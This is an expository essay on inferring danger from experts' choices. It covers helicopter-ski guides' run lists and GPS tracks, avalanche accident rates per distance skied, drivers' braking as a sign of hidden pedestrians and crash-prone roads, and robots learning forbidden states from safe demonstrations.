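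Guides make useful demonstrators because they know more than they can easily explain. Haegeli and Atkins, in *Managing the physical risk from avalanches in a helicopter skiing operation*, argue that experts in complex situations decide so intuitively that they struggle to state their rules. Surveys can instead ask guides to make hypothetical choices, but the descriptions leave out much of what a guide would see on the mountain.

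Haegeli and Atkins describe how guides choose terrain at Galena, a lodge in British Columbia with almost 300 named ski runs. Each morning the guides assess the avalanche danger and agree on a "run list", which marks open runs green, closed runs red, and runs they did not discuss black. During the day, a lead guide picks from the open runs, and each guide then chooses a line down the slope. In the winter of 2015/16, guides carried GPS units that logged their positions every four seconds and recorded 1,782 descents.

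The run list includes judgements about slopes that nobody skied that day, while the GPS tracks show exactly which ground the guides accepted. The guides need only one acceptable line to open a run, so an open run can still contain dangerous slopes. That line is weak evidence about the ground on either side.

### From ski tracks to a severity map

In 2016, Thumlert and Haegeli, in *Can we derive an avalanche terrain severity rating from observed terrain selection*, tested whether GPS tracks alone could produce a map of avalanche terrain. They tracked lead guides at another Canadian company, Mike Wiegele Helicopter Skiing, over two winters and 10,592 runs. For each point on a track they looked up four features:

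- the steepness of the slope
- the density of trees
- whether the slope bulged or dipped on the way down
- whether the ground formed a ridge or a gully from side to side

The researchers kept only the steepest tenth or so of the terrain, since even a demanding run includes gentle stretches. They also dropped days when poor flying weather or bad snow had limited the guides' choices. This left 95,773 points from 3,959 runs.

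The statistical model, an ordered logistic regression, relates the terrain that guides skied to the danger rating they gave the day. In simplified form,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − s

P is the probability that the guides rated the day at a given level of danger or worse. Each level has its own threshold θ, and the severity score s is the sum of the contributions of the four features. The full model also allows for differences between winters and for the combined effect of steepness and trees.

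Suppose θ is 0 for the more dangerous half of the scale. If guides skied ground with a score of −2, there is an 88% chance that they had rated the day in that half, compared with 12% for ground with a score of 2. Ground gets a high score because guides seldom ski it on days they consider dangerous.

Thumlert and Haegeli then applied the formula to the company's whole area, including places no guide had skied. They drew one map for each danger rating, treating a high probability as a sign that guides would accept the terrain on such a day. The maps for less dangerous days show more severe terrain as acceptable. The probabilities also depend on how common each rating was, because in a winter with few dangerous days, guides would ski even gentle slopes mostly on safer days. The ranking of slopes is therefore more reliable than the exact probabilities.

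Steepness had the largest effect on the score. Below 26 degrees, trees made little difference, but above that, guides skied open slopes on safer days than they skied wooded slopes. Thumlert and Haegeli note that this fits an earlier set of 95 fatal avalanches, none of them on slopes below 26 degrees. Those avalanches provide some evidence from real harm, although the count is not adjusted for how much people ski on each kind of slope.

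The main check compared the model's severity scores with a map that professionals had drawn using the Avalanche Terrain Exposure Scale, which classes terrain as simple, challenging or complex. The scores differed clearly between the three classes. But guides had helped to create that scale, so the comparison shows only that guides' behavior matches professionals' judgments of terrain, and both could share the same mistakes. The model also left out avalanches that start higher up the mountain, so a gentle slope beneath a large avalanche path could get a low score.

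Sterchi, Haegeli and Mair (2019) point out in *Exploring the relationship between avalanche hazard and run list terrain choices* that a further GPS study, by Thumlert and Haegeli (2018), did not account for the earlier stages of the guides' decision. If a track avoids a steep bowl, the guide may have rejected the bowl on the spot, or the whole team may have closed it that morning.

### Predicting the morning's run list

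In *Development of operational decision support tools for mechanized ski guiding*, Sykes, Haegeli and colleagues (2025) trained three models on seven winters of run list codes for 192 runs at Galena. The models predicted whether each run would open, close, or stay green, red or black.

The models' inputs are the previous day's code, the terrain, the day's conditions and the practicalities of running the lodge, such as flight distance. For the terrain, the researchers simulated avalanches from 111,937 possible starting areas and estimated the force and depth of the snow that could reach each run. The conditions include new snow, recent avalanches and the guides' own danger assessments.

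The first model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with probabilities attached. Atkins, a long-time guide at Galena, supplied most of its structure, and the researchers calculated the probabilities from the data. The second model, a random forest, combines the votes of 500 decision trees, which each sort cases through a series of simple tests. The third uses gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another, each correcting errors of the earlier ones.

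The researchers tested the network on about 27,000 codes and each of the other two models on about 21,000. Always guessing that an open run would stay open would have been right 57% to 59% of the time. A stricter baseline is to repeat the previous day's code, which would be right for the share of codes that stayed the same in each test set.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of repeating yesterday's code | Closings predicted | Openings predicted |
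|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 84.6% | 89.2% | 28% | 24% |
| Random forest | 91.9% | 88.0% | 70% | 50% |
| Gradient boosting | 93.3% | 88.1% | 72% | 57% |

The Bayesian network did worse than repeating the previous day's list, and gradient boosting beat it by only about five percentage points. However, repeating the list can never predict a change, and guides need the most help with changes, so Sykes and colleagues gave up some overall accuracy to catch more of them. Weighting errors on rare outcomes more heavily lowered the random forest's accuracy by 0.8 points but raised the share of closings it predicted by 15 points.

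Even the best model predicted that a run would stay open in 236 of the 1,251 cases where guides closed one. Those are the most dangerous errors if the guides were right, though some of the predictions were correct if the guides were too cautious.

The scores cannot settle this because they measure how well the models agree with guides, not how well they predict avalanches. A model that matched every code would also reproduce any mistakes among them. Sykes and colleagues acknowledge that their data may include errors, biases and undesirable practices, and that it may be impossible to tell which decisions were correct. Some of the agreement is also circular. The random forest and gradient boosting models take as an input the guides' "strategic mindset", such as "stepping out" into more serious terrain or "stepping back" from it. When guides say they are stepping back and then close runs, the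 model is partly using one of their judgements to predict another.

Sterchi and Haegeli (2019), in *A method of deriving operation-specific ski run classes*, cite a finding that poor terrain choice is among the most common errors professional guides make. They also report 81 avalanche deaths in 44 accidents in Canadian helicopter and snowcat skiing between 1970 and 2016. Fatal accidents are too rare to correct most misjudgements, because a guide can ski a dangerous slope many times before it slides.

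### Why guides pass up a run

A run may be closed or unused even when nothing is wrong with its snowpack. *Quantitative examination of terrain perception and its effect on ski run choices* (2019), a thesis from Simon Fraser University, surveyed guides at two companies about their runs' access, skiing quality, potential hazard and "guideability", and linked these perceptions to how often guides used the runs at one company. It found that guides weigh hazards against operational benefits, so how often a run is used reflects both.

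Weather makes it hard to tell whether guides avoided a run because it was dangerous or because they couldn't reach it. A storm raises the avalanche danger, but it also keeps helicopters from reaching distant runs and covers the nearby ones in fresh snow. A researcher who saw guides abandon the distant runs after every storm could easily overestimate how dangerous those runs were. Sykes and colleagues found that runs opened more often in clear weather, probably because guides could fly to more of them.

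Black codes are especially ambiguous. A run may be coded black because it has too little snow, because it is too far away, because the guides are unsure about it, or because it is so obviously dangerous that nobody needs to discuss it. Discarding black codes to exclude runs coded black for practical reasons would also discard some of the most dangerous cases.

Better records can solve part of this problem. At Northern Escape, another Canadian company, guides use separate codes for runs closed because of avalanches and runs closed for other reasons, such as crevasses or poor skiing. Sterchi and colleagues analysed 26,488 of the company's codes over six winters and found that rising avalanche danger affected steep alpine runs much more than gentle ones. Some of those steep runs offer guests "life-changing" skiing. Closing one is better evidence of perceived danger than leaving a dull run unused,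 because the guides are giving up good skiing.

Recent skiing also had a strong effect on whether a run was open. Guides know more about runs they have just skied, so they can open them with more confidence. Attractive runs therefore tend to stay open partly because guides visit them often, while an unvisited run may stay closed because the guides are uncertain about it. Regular skiing can also make a run safer by breaking up weak layers before more snow buries them. An outsider who copied the guides' choice on a similar slope that is not skied regularly could be in more danger than the guides were.

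Guides' choices also reflect habit. Haegeli and Atkins report that guiding teams are usually sceptical of suggestions to depart from established patterns, "regardless of merit". If a run stays closed for twenty days, guides may therefore have made far fewer than twenty fresh judgements about it.

### Counting accidents against distance skied

Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, collected data on 784 Swiss avalanche accidents from 14 winters in which an avalanche caught at least one ski tourer. To estimate exposure, they used GPS tracks that skiers had shared, mostly through mountaineering websites. They marked a point every ten metres along each track and kept the 2.1 million points in avalanche terrain.

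The relative risk of two conditions, such as two levels of forecast danger, is

(accidents₁ / points₁) / (accidents₂ / points₂)

Since 100,000 points represent 1,000 kilometres, the counts can be converted into accidents per distance:

| Forecast danger | Accidents | Recorded distance | Accidents per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 29 | 5,320 km | 5 |
| 2, moderate | 353 | 11,836 km | 30 |
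| 3, considerable | 401 | 4,210 km | 95 |
| 4, high | 1 | 11 km | 95 |

The rates in the last column are far too high because the tracks cover only a small sample of all ski tours. The ratios between the rates are still meaningful if skiers shared the same proportion of their tours at every danger level, but Winkler and colleagues could not verify this.

Level 3 had only 14% more accidents than level 2, but people skied much less at level 3, so the risk per kilometre was 3.2 times as high. The figure for level 4 is based on one accident and 11 kilometres of skiing, which is too little data to tell whether the risk stops rising there.

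Correcting for how often people ski a slope can also make it look less dangerous. North-facing slopes had 3.6 times as many accidents as south-west-facing ones, but people also skied them more, so the risk was only 2.1 times as high. An influential Swiss planning method had assumed that avoiding slopes facing the northern half of the compass cut risk by a factor of three. Winkler and colleagues found a factor of about 1.7 and suggest the older method overestimated the effect because it ignored how often people skied on each side.

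People report minor accidents more often around Davos, where the Swiss avalanche institute is based, so the accident records are uneven. When the researchers counted only serious accidents, the increase from level 2 to level 3 was 3.7-fold instead of 3.2-fold, so the main pattern does not depend on the minor ones.

Even the corrected figures measure the risk skiers took after adjusting to the conditions. The steepest part of a typical tour was 41 degrees at level 1 and 37 at level 3. If skiers had kept to the same slopes, the risk would probably have risen more sharply. Winkler and colleagues judge the adjustment small, but they could not measure how well skiers avoided the weak spots on a slope.

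### What each method can detect

Guides' choices can reveal a suspected danger before anyone is hurt. Sterchi and Haegeli give an avalanche death rate of 14.4 per million skier days for 1997 to 2016. At that rate, a lodge with 44 guests skiing on 113 days a winter would average about one death every 14 years. No one could identify the dangerous runs from so few deaths across almost 300 runs, but the guides rate the runs every morning.

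Accident rates can reveal dangers that skiers and experts underestimate. Winkler and colleagues found that risk rose about fourfold between 1,900 and 2,700 metres, although most older planning methods did not directly account for elevation. But, as with the roe deer and lynx, accident rates give no information about places that nobody uses, and they can hide danger that people manage well.

Suppose one slope slides under 1 in 10,000 skiers on any day. A second slope has the same risk on safe days, but on dangerous days it would slide under 1 in 1,000, so guides keep it closed. Both slopes will have the same accident rate per descent. The run list would show the difference in hazard, provided the guides had correctly recognised the dangerous days.

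Avalanches that skiers did not trigger could help researchers check the guides' judgement. Researchers could record which runs the guides closed each morning, then compare how many avalanches came down, naturally or after guides used explosives, on open and closed runs with similar terrain. They would have to exclude runs that guides closed because an avalanche had already come down, and search distant runs for avalanches as carefully as nearby ones. The test would be imperfect because natural avalanches differ from those that skiers set off.

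## What drivers' braking shows about hidden pedestrians and dangerous roads

Inferences from a driver's braking are much easier to check than inferences from a guide's caution on a slope. A pedestrian hidden behind a van usually walks into view within seconds, but a guide can misjudge a slope for years without an avalanche revealing the mistake. Braking can indicate a temporary hazard, such as that pedestrian, or a lasting one, such as a motorway merge where cars keep cutting across each other. Engineers want self-driving cars to use other drivers' braking to detect hidden people, and road agencies could use it to find dangerous roads before many people are hurt.

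### Drivers as sensors

A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing, but a car ahead in the next lane blocks its view. The driver of that car can see the crossing, so if the driver slows down, someone may be stepping into the road.

Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method in *People as Sensors*. Their program divides the ground into an occupancy grid and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. The self-driving car's sensors can determine whether the cells in view are occupied, but the hidden cells remain uncertain.

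The program then learns how drivers behave when a given cell is occupied and when it is empty. It describes each moment of driving by the distance to the crossing, along with ten speed readings and ten acceleration readings from the previous half second. It sorts these descriptions into ten typical snippets of driving, which the researchers call "actionlets", and counts how often each one occurs with the cell occupied and with it empty.

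Finally, the program applies Bayes' rule to each cell, using these counts and the driver's action to revise the sensors' estimate. Updating each cell separately keeps the calculation manageable, but it means that if a pedestrian in any of three neighbouring cells would make a driver brake, braking raises the probability for all three, even though one pedestrian is enough to explain it.

To test the method, five people each spent about an hour in a driving simulator. They made 1,440 approaches to a crossing at 10 to 15 miles an hour. Nobody appeared in half of them, so that the drivers could not count on meeting a pedestrian. In the other half, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop and either crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow down or stayed at the roadside. The researchers then added a simulated self-driving car that could not see past the human driver.

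They scored each map by how far its occupied and empty cells lay from those of the true map, with zero being a perfect score. The average error was 0.169 for maps that used the drivers' actions and 1.085 for standard maps, which did not. The standard maps were a weak baseline because they had no information about the hidden area.

The gap was also widest at the start of each run, 0.218 against 1.863, when the driver had had little time to react. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from learning the usual layout around the crossing. A stricter test would have compared the method with a map based on that layout but not on the driver's braking.

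Afolabi and colleagues also used 346 video clips of real drivers meeting pedestrians. The clips had no speed measurements, only labels for what the car was doing, so the program estimated where the pedestrian was instead of filling in a grid. A program with no information would have given the pedestrian's true position a probability of 0.064.

| What the car was doing | Probability given to the true position |
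|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly at a steady speed | 0.027 |
| Moving fast at a steady speed | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the pedestrian's true position four times as probable in the program's estimate. A slowing car would give an earlier warning, but it raised the probability by only a quarter. When the car was moving steadily, the program did worse than it would have with no information, which Afolabi and colleagues attribute to a lack of context and to the small number of such moments in their data.

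The scoring may also have contributed. It depended on the pedestrian's true position, so it covered only moments when a pedestrian was present. A car that keeps going fast is good evidence that nobody is directly in front of it, but recognising an empty crossing did not improve the score.

### One action with several causes

In *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) calculated the probability of an action from drivers' preferences. Their program estimates from recorded driving how much drivers dislike such things as delay and danger. It then calculates how undesirable the observed action would be in each possible hidden scene, and treats actions as exponentially less likely the more undesirable they are.

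For example, suppose braking on an empty road is 2 units worse for a driver than carrying on, and carrying on towards a pedestrian is 5 units worse than braking. The driver then brakes with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, on an empty road, and with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99%, when there is a pedestrian. Seeing the driver brake makes the odds of a pedestrian about eight times as high.

The same reasoning applies when drivers show no caution. If cars keep turning left across a road that the self-driving car cannot see, the road is probably clear. But Sun and colleagues tested their program only in simulation. When learning what drivers care about, they also assumed that the drivers had perceived everything correctly, so someone who drove on because they had overlooked a cyclist would appear not to care about cyclists.

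Steady driving is ambiguous, because a driver may hold the same speed on an open road and in flowing traffic. In *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021) account for this with a program that uses one second of a car's movement to produce several possible maps of the space ahead of it, each with a probability. For a car at constant speed, the two most likely maps might show a free lane and a line of traffic.

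The program also combines the maps from several drivers. It uses evidential theory, which keeps separate totals for evidence that a cell is occupied, evidence that it is empty, and missing evidence. With the researchers' settings, if one driver's behaviour suggests a 60% chance that a hidden cell is occupied, four such drivers together raise it to 81%.

That calculation treats the drivers as independent. But in one scene that Itkina and colleagues show, four drivers have stopped while a hidden car passes, and some may have stopped only because the car in front did.

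The researchers tested the new program on overhead recordings of a real junction without traffic lights, which showed what was in the hidden areas. The program classified 72% of hidden cells correctly, compared with 68% for the method of Afolabi and colleagues, which the researchers had extended to several drivers. However, it recognised only 66% of the occupied cells, while the older method recognised 83%. Most hidden cells were empty, so the overall score is a poor measure of how many vehicles the program missed, which matters most when a car is about to pull out.

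Itkina and colleagues note that their program better captured the general pattern of occupied and empty space. Its accuracy rose to 77% when they scored only the best of its three most likely maps, but a car on the road could not identify the best of the three.

The most recent of these programs, from January 2026, looks for hidden cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, point out that a driver may slow for a pedestrian, a traffic jam or a parking space. They started from SceneInformer, a 2024 program that places a point every 1.5 metres in hidden areas and estimates whether a road user is at each one. Its training penalised missed road users so heavily that it marked far too many points. At the settings its designers used to report its accuracy, fewer than 2% of the points it marked were correct.

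The new program, MatchInformer, pairs each real road user with exactly one predicted point during training. The training rewards a prediction even if it is slightly off, which reduces the benefit of marking the surrounding points as well. The researchers compared the programs on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With errors of up to two metres allowed, MatchInformer scored 0.40 and SceneInformer 0.27. When other vehicles blocked as much of the view as possible, the scores fell to 0.28 and 0.18.

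Even these scores do not measure how much the programs learned from other drivers' reactions. Some of the hidden vehicles had been visible a moment earlier, so a program could estimate where they were from their last known speed and direction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show two scenes that each include a car that had never been visible. Both programs missed the car in one scene and gave it some probability in the other. Because the programs make this many errors, a self-driving car could reasonably slow down when another driver brakes, but it would be unwise to treat a lack of braking as a reason to speed up.

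### Counting hard braking across a road network

One driver may brake for a parking space, but that is unlikely to explain why hundreds of drivers brake hard at the same spot. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google Research, Virginia Tech and others, tested whether such spots also have more crashes. Its data came from drivers navigating in cars that used Android Auto, Google's software for running phone apps on a car's screen. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold for hard braking as 3 metres per second squared, or losing about 11 kilometres an hour every second.

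The researchers compared braking in September 2025 with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Local road segments averaged about four crashes each over the ten years, so a year or two without a crash is weak evidence that a segment is safe. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many segments as crashes were. That figure seems to compare one month of braking with one month of crashes, and ten years of crash reports would cover many more segments.

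The study used negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts, which vary more from place to place than pure chance would produce. In simplified form,

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁ log(braking rate) + other factors)

The braking rate is the number of hard-braking events per mile driven. The other factors are the type of road, the number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, ramps, and how much the road turns. The model includes them so that a difference due to ramps, for example, is not attributed to braking.

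The coefficient β₁ was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate would have 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many segments even a tiny effect can be. In California, a ramp multiplied expected crashes by about three and a half, so the presence of a ramp was far more useful for predicting crashes than the rate of hard braking.

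Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the difference between the states. One month of braking data is also a noisy measure of a road's usual braking rate, and such noise tends to make a relationship look weaker than it is.

The paper's main example is a merge between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an on-ramp and an off-ramp lie within 100 metres of each other. The merge had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its braking rate was over 70 times the average for Californian freeways. But under the California model, 70 times as much braking predicts only about 9% more crashes.

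Li and colleagues also chose this merge because of its crash record, so it shows that one very dangerous place had a lot of hard braking. The merge was in the top 1% of Californian segments for braking, a group that would contain about 1,000 of the segments in the study. A road agency would need to know how many of those are dangerous, and this one example does not show that.

A low braking rate can also be misleading. Segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes per mile driven than those with the lowest rates above zero. They usually had no hard braking on record because too few tracked cars had used them for any to be recorded.

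Arora and Li call hard braking a "leading" measure, meaning one that warns of crashes before they happen, and Google plans to offer the data to road agencies. But the study recorded the braking after most of the crashes had happened, so it did not test whether braking predicts them. Researchers could test this by ranking roads by this year's hard braking and counting crashes over the next few years.

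*Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk*, published in March 2026, compared harsh braking with crashes on one-mile segments of New Jersey's interstate highways. It used 8.5 million vehicle records and about 45,000 crashes from the same six months of 2024. Each additional harsh-braking event was associated with about 1% more crashes, in a regression model that accounted for the many segments without crashes.

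These percentages are not comparable with Google's, because the New Jersey study counted events and Google measured a rate. Counts rise with traffic, so a busy mile will tend to have more hard braking and more crashes. The New Jersey study also used a lower threshold, 6 feet (1.8 metres) per second squared, so it would have included more ordinary braking.

### Why hard braking records surprise

Drivers often brake hard because something unexpected has happened. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström of the self-driving car company Waymo tested ways to measure this surprise. One standard measure is −log P, where P is the probability the observer had assigned to what then happened. An event that seemed 50% likely scores 0.7, and one that seemed 1% likely scores 4.6. They applied such measures to real traffic, including a case where a car stopped abruptly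 in the middle of a turn and forced the driver behind to respond. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a related model, in which reaction time is measured from the moment the driver's expectation fails.

A driver who expects the danger may never need to brake hard. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/(2d). If a child steps out from behind a hedge and a driver has 25 metres to brake, stopping from 50 kilometres an hour takes 3.9 metres per second squared, which Google would record as hard braking. Another driver who knows the hedge and has already slowed to 30 needs only 1.4, which neither Google nor the New Jersey researchers would record. If every driver slows down in advance, there may be no hard braking or crashes at the hedge, even though a child could step out from behind it just as easily.

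*The Harsh Truth* (La Grotteria, Santi and colleagues, 2026) mapped 3.4 million sudden brakings and accelerations on 24,673 street segments in Milan. Total scores for harsh driving were higher on wide, open streets than on narrow ones lined with buildings. Wide streets may have scored high partly because they carry more traffic, but street width was still among the strongest predictors in a model that included traffic. Drivers may also slow down on narrow streets because they expect someone to step out. If so, a map of harsh driving would make those streets look safe because drivers consider them dangerous.

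Streets with cycle routes are another possible example. After adjusting for traffic, speed limit and street width, La Grotteria and colleagues found that scores were 19.5% higher beside painted cycle lanes than beside separated cycle paths, but only 11.5% higher where cyclists shared the road with cars. Perhaps drivers who share a lane with cyclists expect trouble and leave more room. The differences could also come from the neighbourhoods, since painted and shared routes are more common in dense districts. The researchers had no access to crash records, so they could not check whether any of these streets were dangerous.

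An older British experiment did compare drivers' expectations with accidents. In Watts and Quimby's *Aspects of Road Layout That Affect Drivers' Perception and Risk Taking* (1980), 60 people drove a 16-mile route and rated the chance of a near miss at 45 places. The researchers ranked the same places by daylight injury accidents per vehicle over four years. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

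The five places whose danger drivers overestimated most, including a humpback bridge and a level crossing, had no accidents. The five they underestimated most, including a rural hilltop and a stretch of fast road near a picnic area, had eleven. *What's the Risk?* (Charlton, Starkey and colleagues, 2014) repeats the earlier study's suggestion that drivers may have avoided accidents at some places because they thought them dangerous, and had more at others because they thought them safe.

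But five places with no accidents are weak evidence. Only about 97 vehicles an hour crossed the humpback bridge. A junction with the same traffic ranked as the fifth most dangerous of the 45 places because of a single accident. One accident at the bridge would have made the drivers' fear look justified.

Drivers don't notice some dangers until it is too late. Charlton and colleagues had 69 people rate the risk from moment to moment while watching videos of rural roads in New Zealand. They compared these ratings with safety scores based on the roads' design, which reflect expert judgement rather than counts of harm. The correlation was 0.77 without junctions but only 0.08 with them, because participants did not see how risky junctions were. Participants also underrated ditches and poles close to the road. Drivers have no reason to brake for a roadside pole, so a map of hard braking probably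 would not show that hazard, even though hitting the pole could turn a minor skid into a fatal crash.

### Braking without serious danger

Congestion causes the opposite error. In a slow queue, drivers may brake sharply many times, but a collision at walking pace rarely injures anyone. The New Jersey study lists congestion, merging lanes and toll plazas as frequent triggers of harsh braking. Google's crash counts include crashes of any severity, so a road with many minor crashes could rank above one with a few fatal ones.

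In Milan, congestion does not seem to have been the main cause of harsh driving. Each of two congestion measures, on its own, explained only 6% to 7% of the variation between streets. Total harsh driving peaked in the rush hours, but the rate relative to traffic peaked at night, especially at weekends. An agency scheduling patrols would therefore choose different times depending on whether it used totals or rates.

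Where drivers brake can help separate routine stops from dangerous ones. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, in which hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. Drivers expect to stop at the line when the light is red, but those who brake hard farther back may be reacting to the end of an unexpected queue.

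To detect dangers that drivers do anticipate, researchers need to record speed before anyone brakes hard. Watts and Quimby calculated a safety margin at 16 places by subtracting the distance a car needs to stop from the distance the driver can see ahead. At one left-hand bend the average margin was −21 metres, so a typical driver would have needed another 21 metres to stop for a fallen tree just out of sight. Drivers' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the margins. They evidently sensed which places were risky but did not slow down enough.

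Connected cars already record their speed. Combined with a map of how far drivers can see at each bend, those records could reveal negative margins on roads with no crashes and little hard braking. They could also show where drivers slow down enough to keep a dangerous bend safe. A road agency would then know not to widen the road or raise the speed limit there just because the bend has had few accidents.

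## How robots infer forbidden states from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning tries to produce a rule that a robot can act on. Engineers supply the reward, records of a demonstrator doing the task safely, and either a simulator or the dynamics, meaning the equations for how each action changes the state. The program then searches for a constraint that explains why the demonstrator passed up behaviour that would have earned more reward.

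The reward serves the same purpose as the measured food in a seed tray. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume engineers know the reward, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

### Finding the most likely constraint

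Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the method on which much later work builds. They assume that a demonstrator usually takes well-rewarded paths but sometimes takes worse ones:

P(path) = exp(βR) / Z

R is the total reward of the path, and Z is the sum of exp(βR) over every path the demonstrator could take. β measures how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the demonstrator almost always takes the best path. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that this formula is meant to match the observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible.

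Forbidding a state removes every path through it, and the remaining paths become more probable because the probabilities must still sum to one. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out any path a demonstrator took.

Taken literally, this would forbid everything that nobody did, because removing an unused path never makes the demonstrations less probable. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time:

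1. The program predicts how often a demonstrator would enter each state or take each action if nothing were forbidden.
2. It sets aside every state and action that appears in a demonstration, since those must be allowed.
3. From the rest, it picks the one that the largest share of predicted paths would include.
4. It predicts the paths again with that state or action forbidden, and measures how much closer they now are to the demonstrations.
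5. If the improvement is above a threshold, it keeps the new constraint and looks for another. Otherwise it discards the new constraint and stops.

Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but the shortfall is limited. Scobee and Sastry prove, for example, that the first three constraints chosen remove at least 70% as much probability as the best possible three. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of this method that also penalises large sets of constraints.

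### What one detour shows

Suppose a demonstrator can reach a goal by going through one floor cell or around it. Each step reduces the reward by one unit, and the route through the cell is four steps shorter. The prior probability that the cell is hazardous is 10%, and a demonstrator who knows of a hazard always goes around it.

A demonstrator facing a safe cell would still go round with probability 1/(1 + e^(4β)). At β = 1 this is 1.8%, so after one detour

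P(hazard | detour) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.018) ≈ 86%

At β = 0.1, the demonstrator is much less careful about saving steps and would go round a safe cell 40% of the time, so the same detour raises the estimated chance of a hazard to only 22%.

| Route through the cell | β | Chance of avoiding a safe cell | Chance of a hazard after one detour | Improvement in fit from forbidding the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
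| Four steps shorter | 1 | 1.8% | 86% | 4.0 |
| Four steps shorter | 0.1 | 40% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Same length | any | 50% | 18% | 0.7 |
| Four steps longer | 1 | 98% | 10% | 0.02 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Scobee and Sastry use it in their stopping rule, with a threshold of 0.1 in their main tests. With that threshold and a single demonstration, the program would forbid the cell even when both routes are the same length and the chance of a hazard is only 18%. The rule does not use the 10% prior, because it treats all constraints as equally likely beforehand.

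More demonstrations reduce this kind of error. If the cell is safe and the routes are equally long, about half of the later demonstrators will walk through it, and the program can no longer forbid it. At β = 0.1, five independent detours in a row would raise the chance of a hazard to 91%.

Scobee and Sastry tested the program on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations of travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The program inferred fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations, and more when the threshold was lower. It also missed a real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Nobody heading for the bottom-right corner would want to make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations did not suggest a ban. A robot that later used the inferred constraints to travel to the top-left corner would lack this one.

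They also tried the method on people. They first used recordings of people crossing an empty floor to estimate the reward, then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded 16 volunteers walking round it. The program divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden, though these were enough to make walking through the others unlikely. It also wrongly marked three other squares.

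### What safe demonstrations cannot reveal

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, studied how much even the best program could learn from safe demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrator always takes the safe path with the highest reward. Any path with a higher reward that the robot could physically follow must then be unsafe, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

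The program generates many paths that score better than the demonstrations on the task's objective. It then looks for maps in which every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every better-scoring path contains at least one unsafe cell. A long path is weak evidence, because any of its cells might be the unsafe one. The program also generates paths that differ from a demonstration at only one cell. If such a path scores better, that cell must be unsafe.

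One example is a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped hazard. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, so there are about 34 million possible maps. Four demonstrations show that 17 cells are safe, which leaves 256 maps. Assuming that the demonstrators avoided shorter paths because those paths crossed unsafe cells leaves three.

Two cells remain uncertain, and every more efficient path that crosses one also crosses the other. At least one of them must be unsafe, but no further demonstration could show which one, or whether both are.

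Safe demonstrations also cannot prove that the interior of a large hazard is unsafe. Suppose a robot moves at most half a metre per step and its demonstrator always walks round a pond ten metres wide. To prove that a particular point in the pond is unsafe, the program must find a shorter path on which every other point is known to be safe. The points before and after it must be on dry land, so it must lie within half a metre of the bank. Chou and colleagues prove that, in general, safe demonstrations can establish only an outer shell of the hazard, no thicker than one step. If the path is continuous, the shell shrinks to the boundary.

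For a robot that only needs to stay out of the pond, knowing the boundary may be enough, but much of the boundary may also be impossible to learn. If a demonstrator is trying to take the shortest path and walks in a straight line, there was no shorter path to avoid. The demonstration therefore shows that the cells on the line are safe but gives no information about the cells beside it. In the experiments, the area that the program could prove unsafe was usually much smaller than the real hazard. Assuming that neighbouring cells tend to be alike let the program fill in more of the map, but it could then no longer guarantee that the cells it marked were unsafe.

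People rarely find the best possible path, so for a test in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues relaxed the assumption that demonstrators do. A human driver steered around a box and between trees, and the program compared other paths with the driver's using a score where lower was better. It treated a path as certainly unsafe if its score was below 90% of the human's. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero, so a score 5% lower than the human's meant a 50% probability. The resulting map had the largest error of any in their experiments, which they had expected because some paths would be mislabeled.

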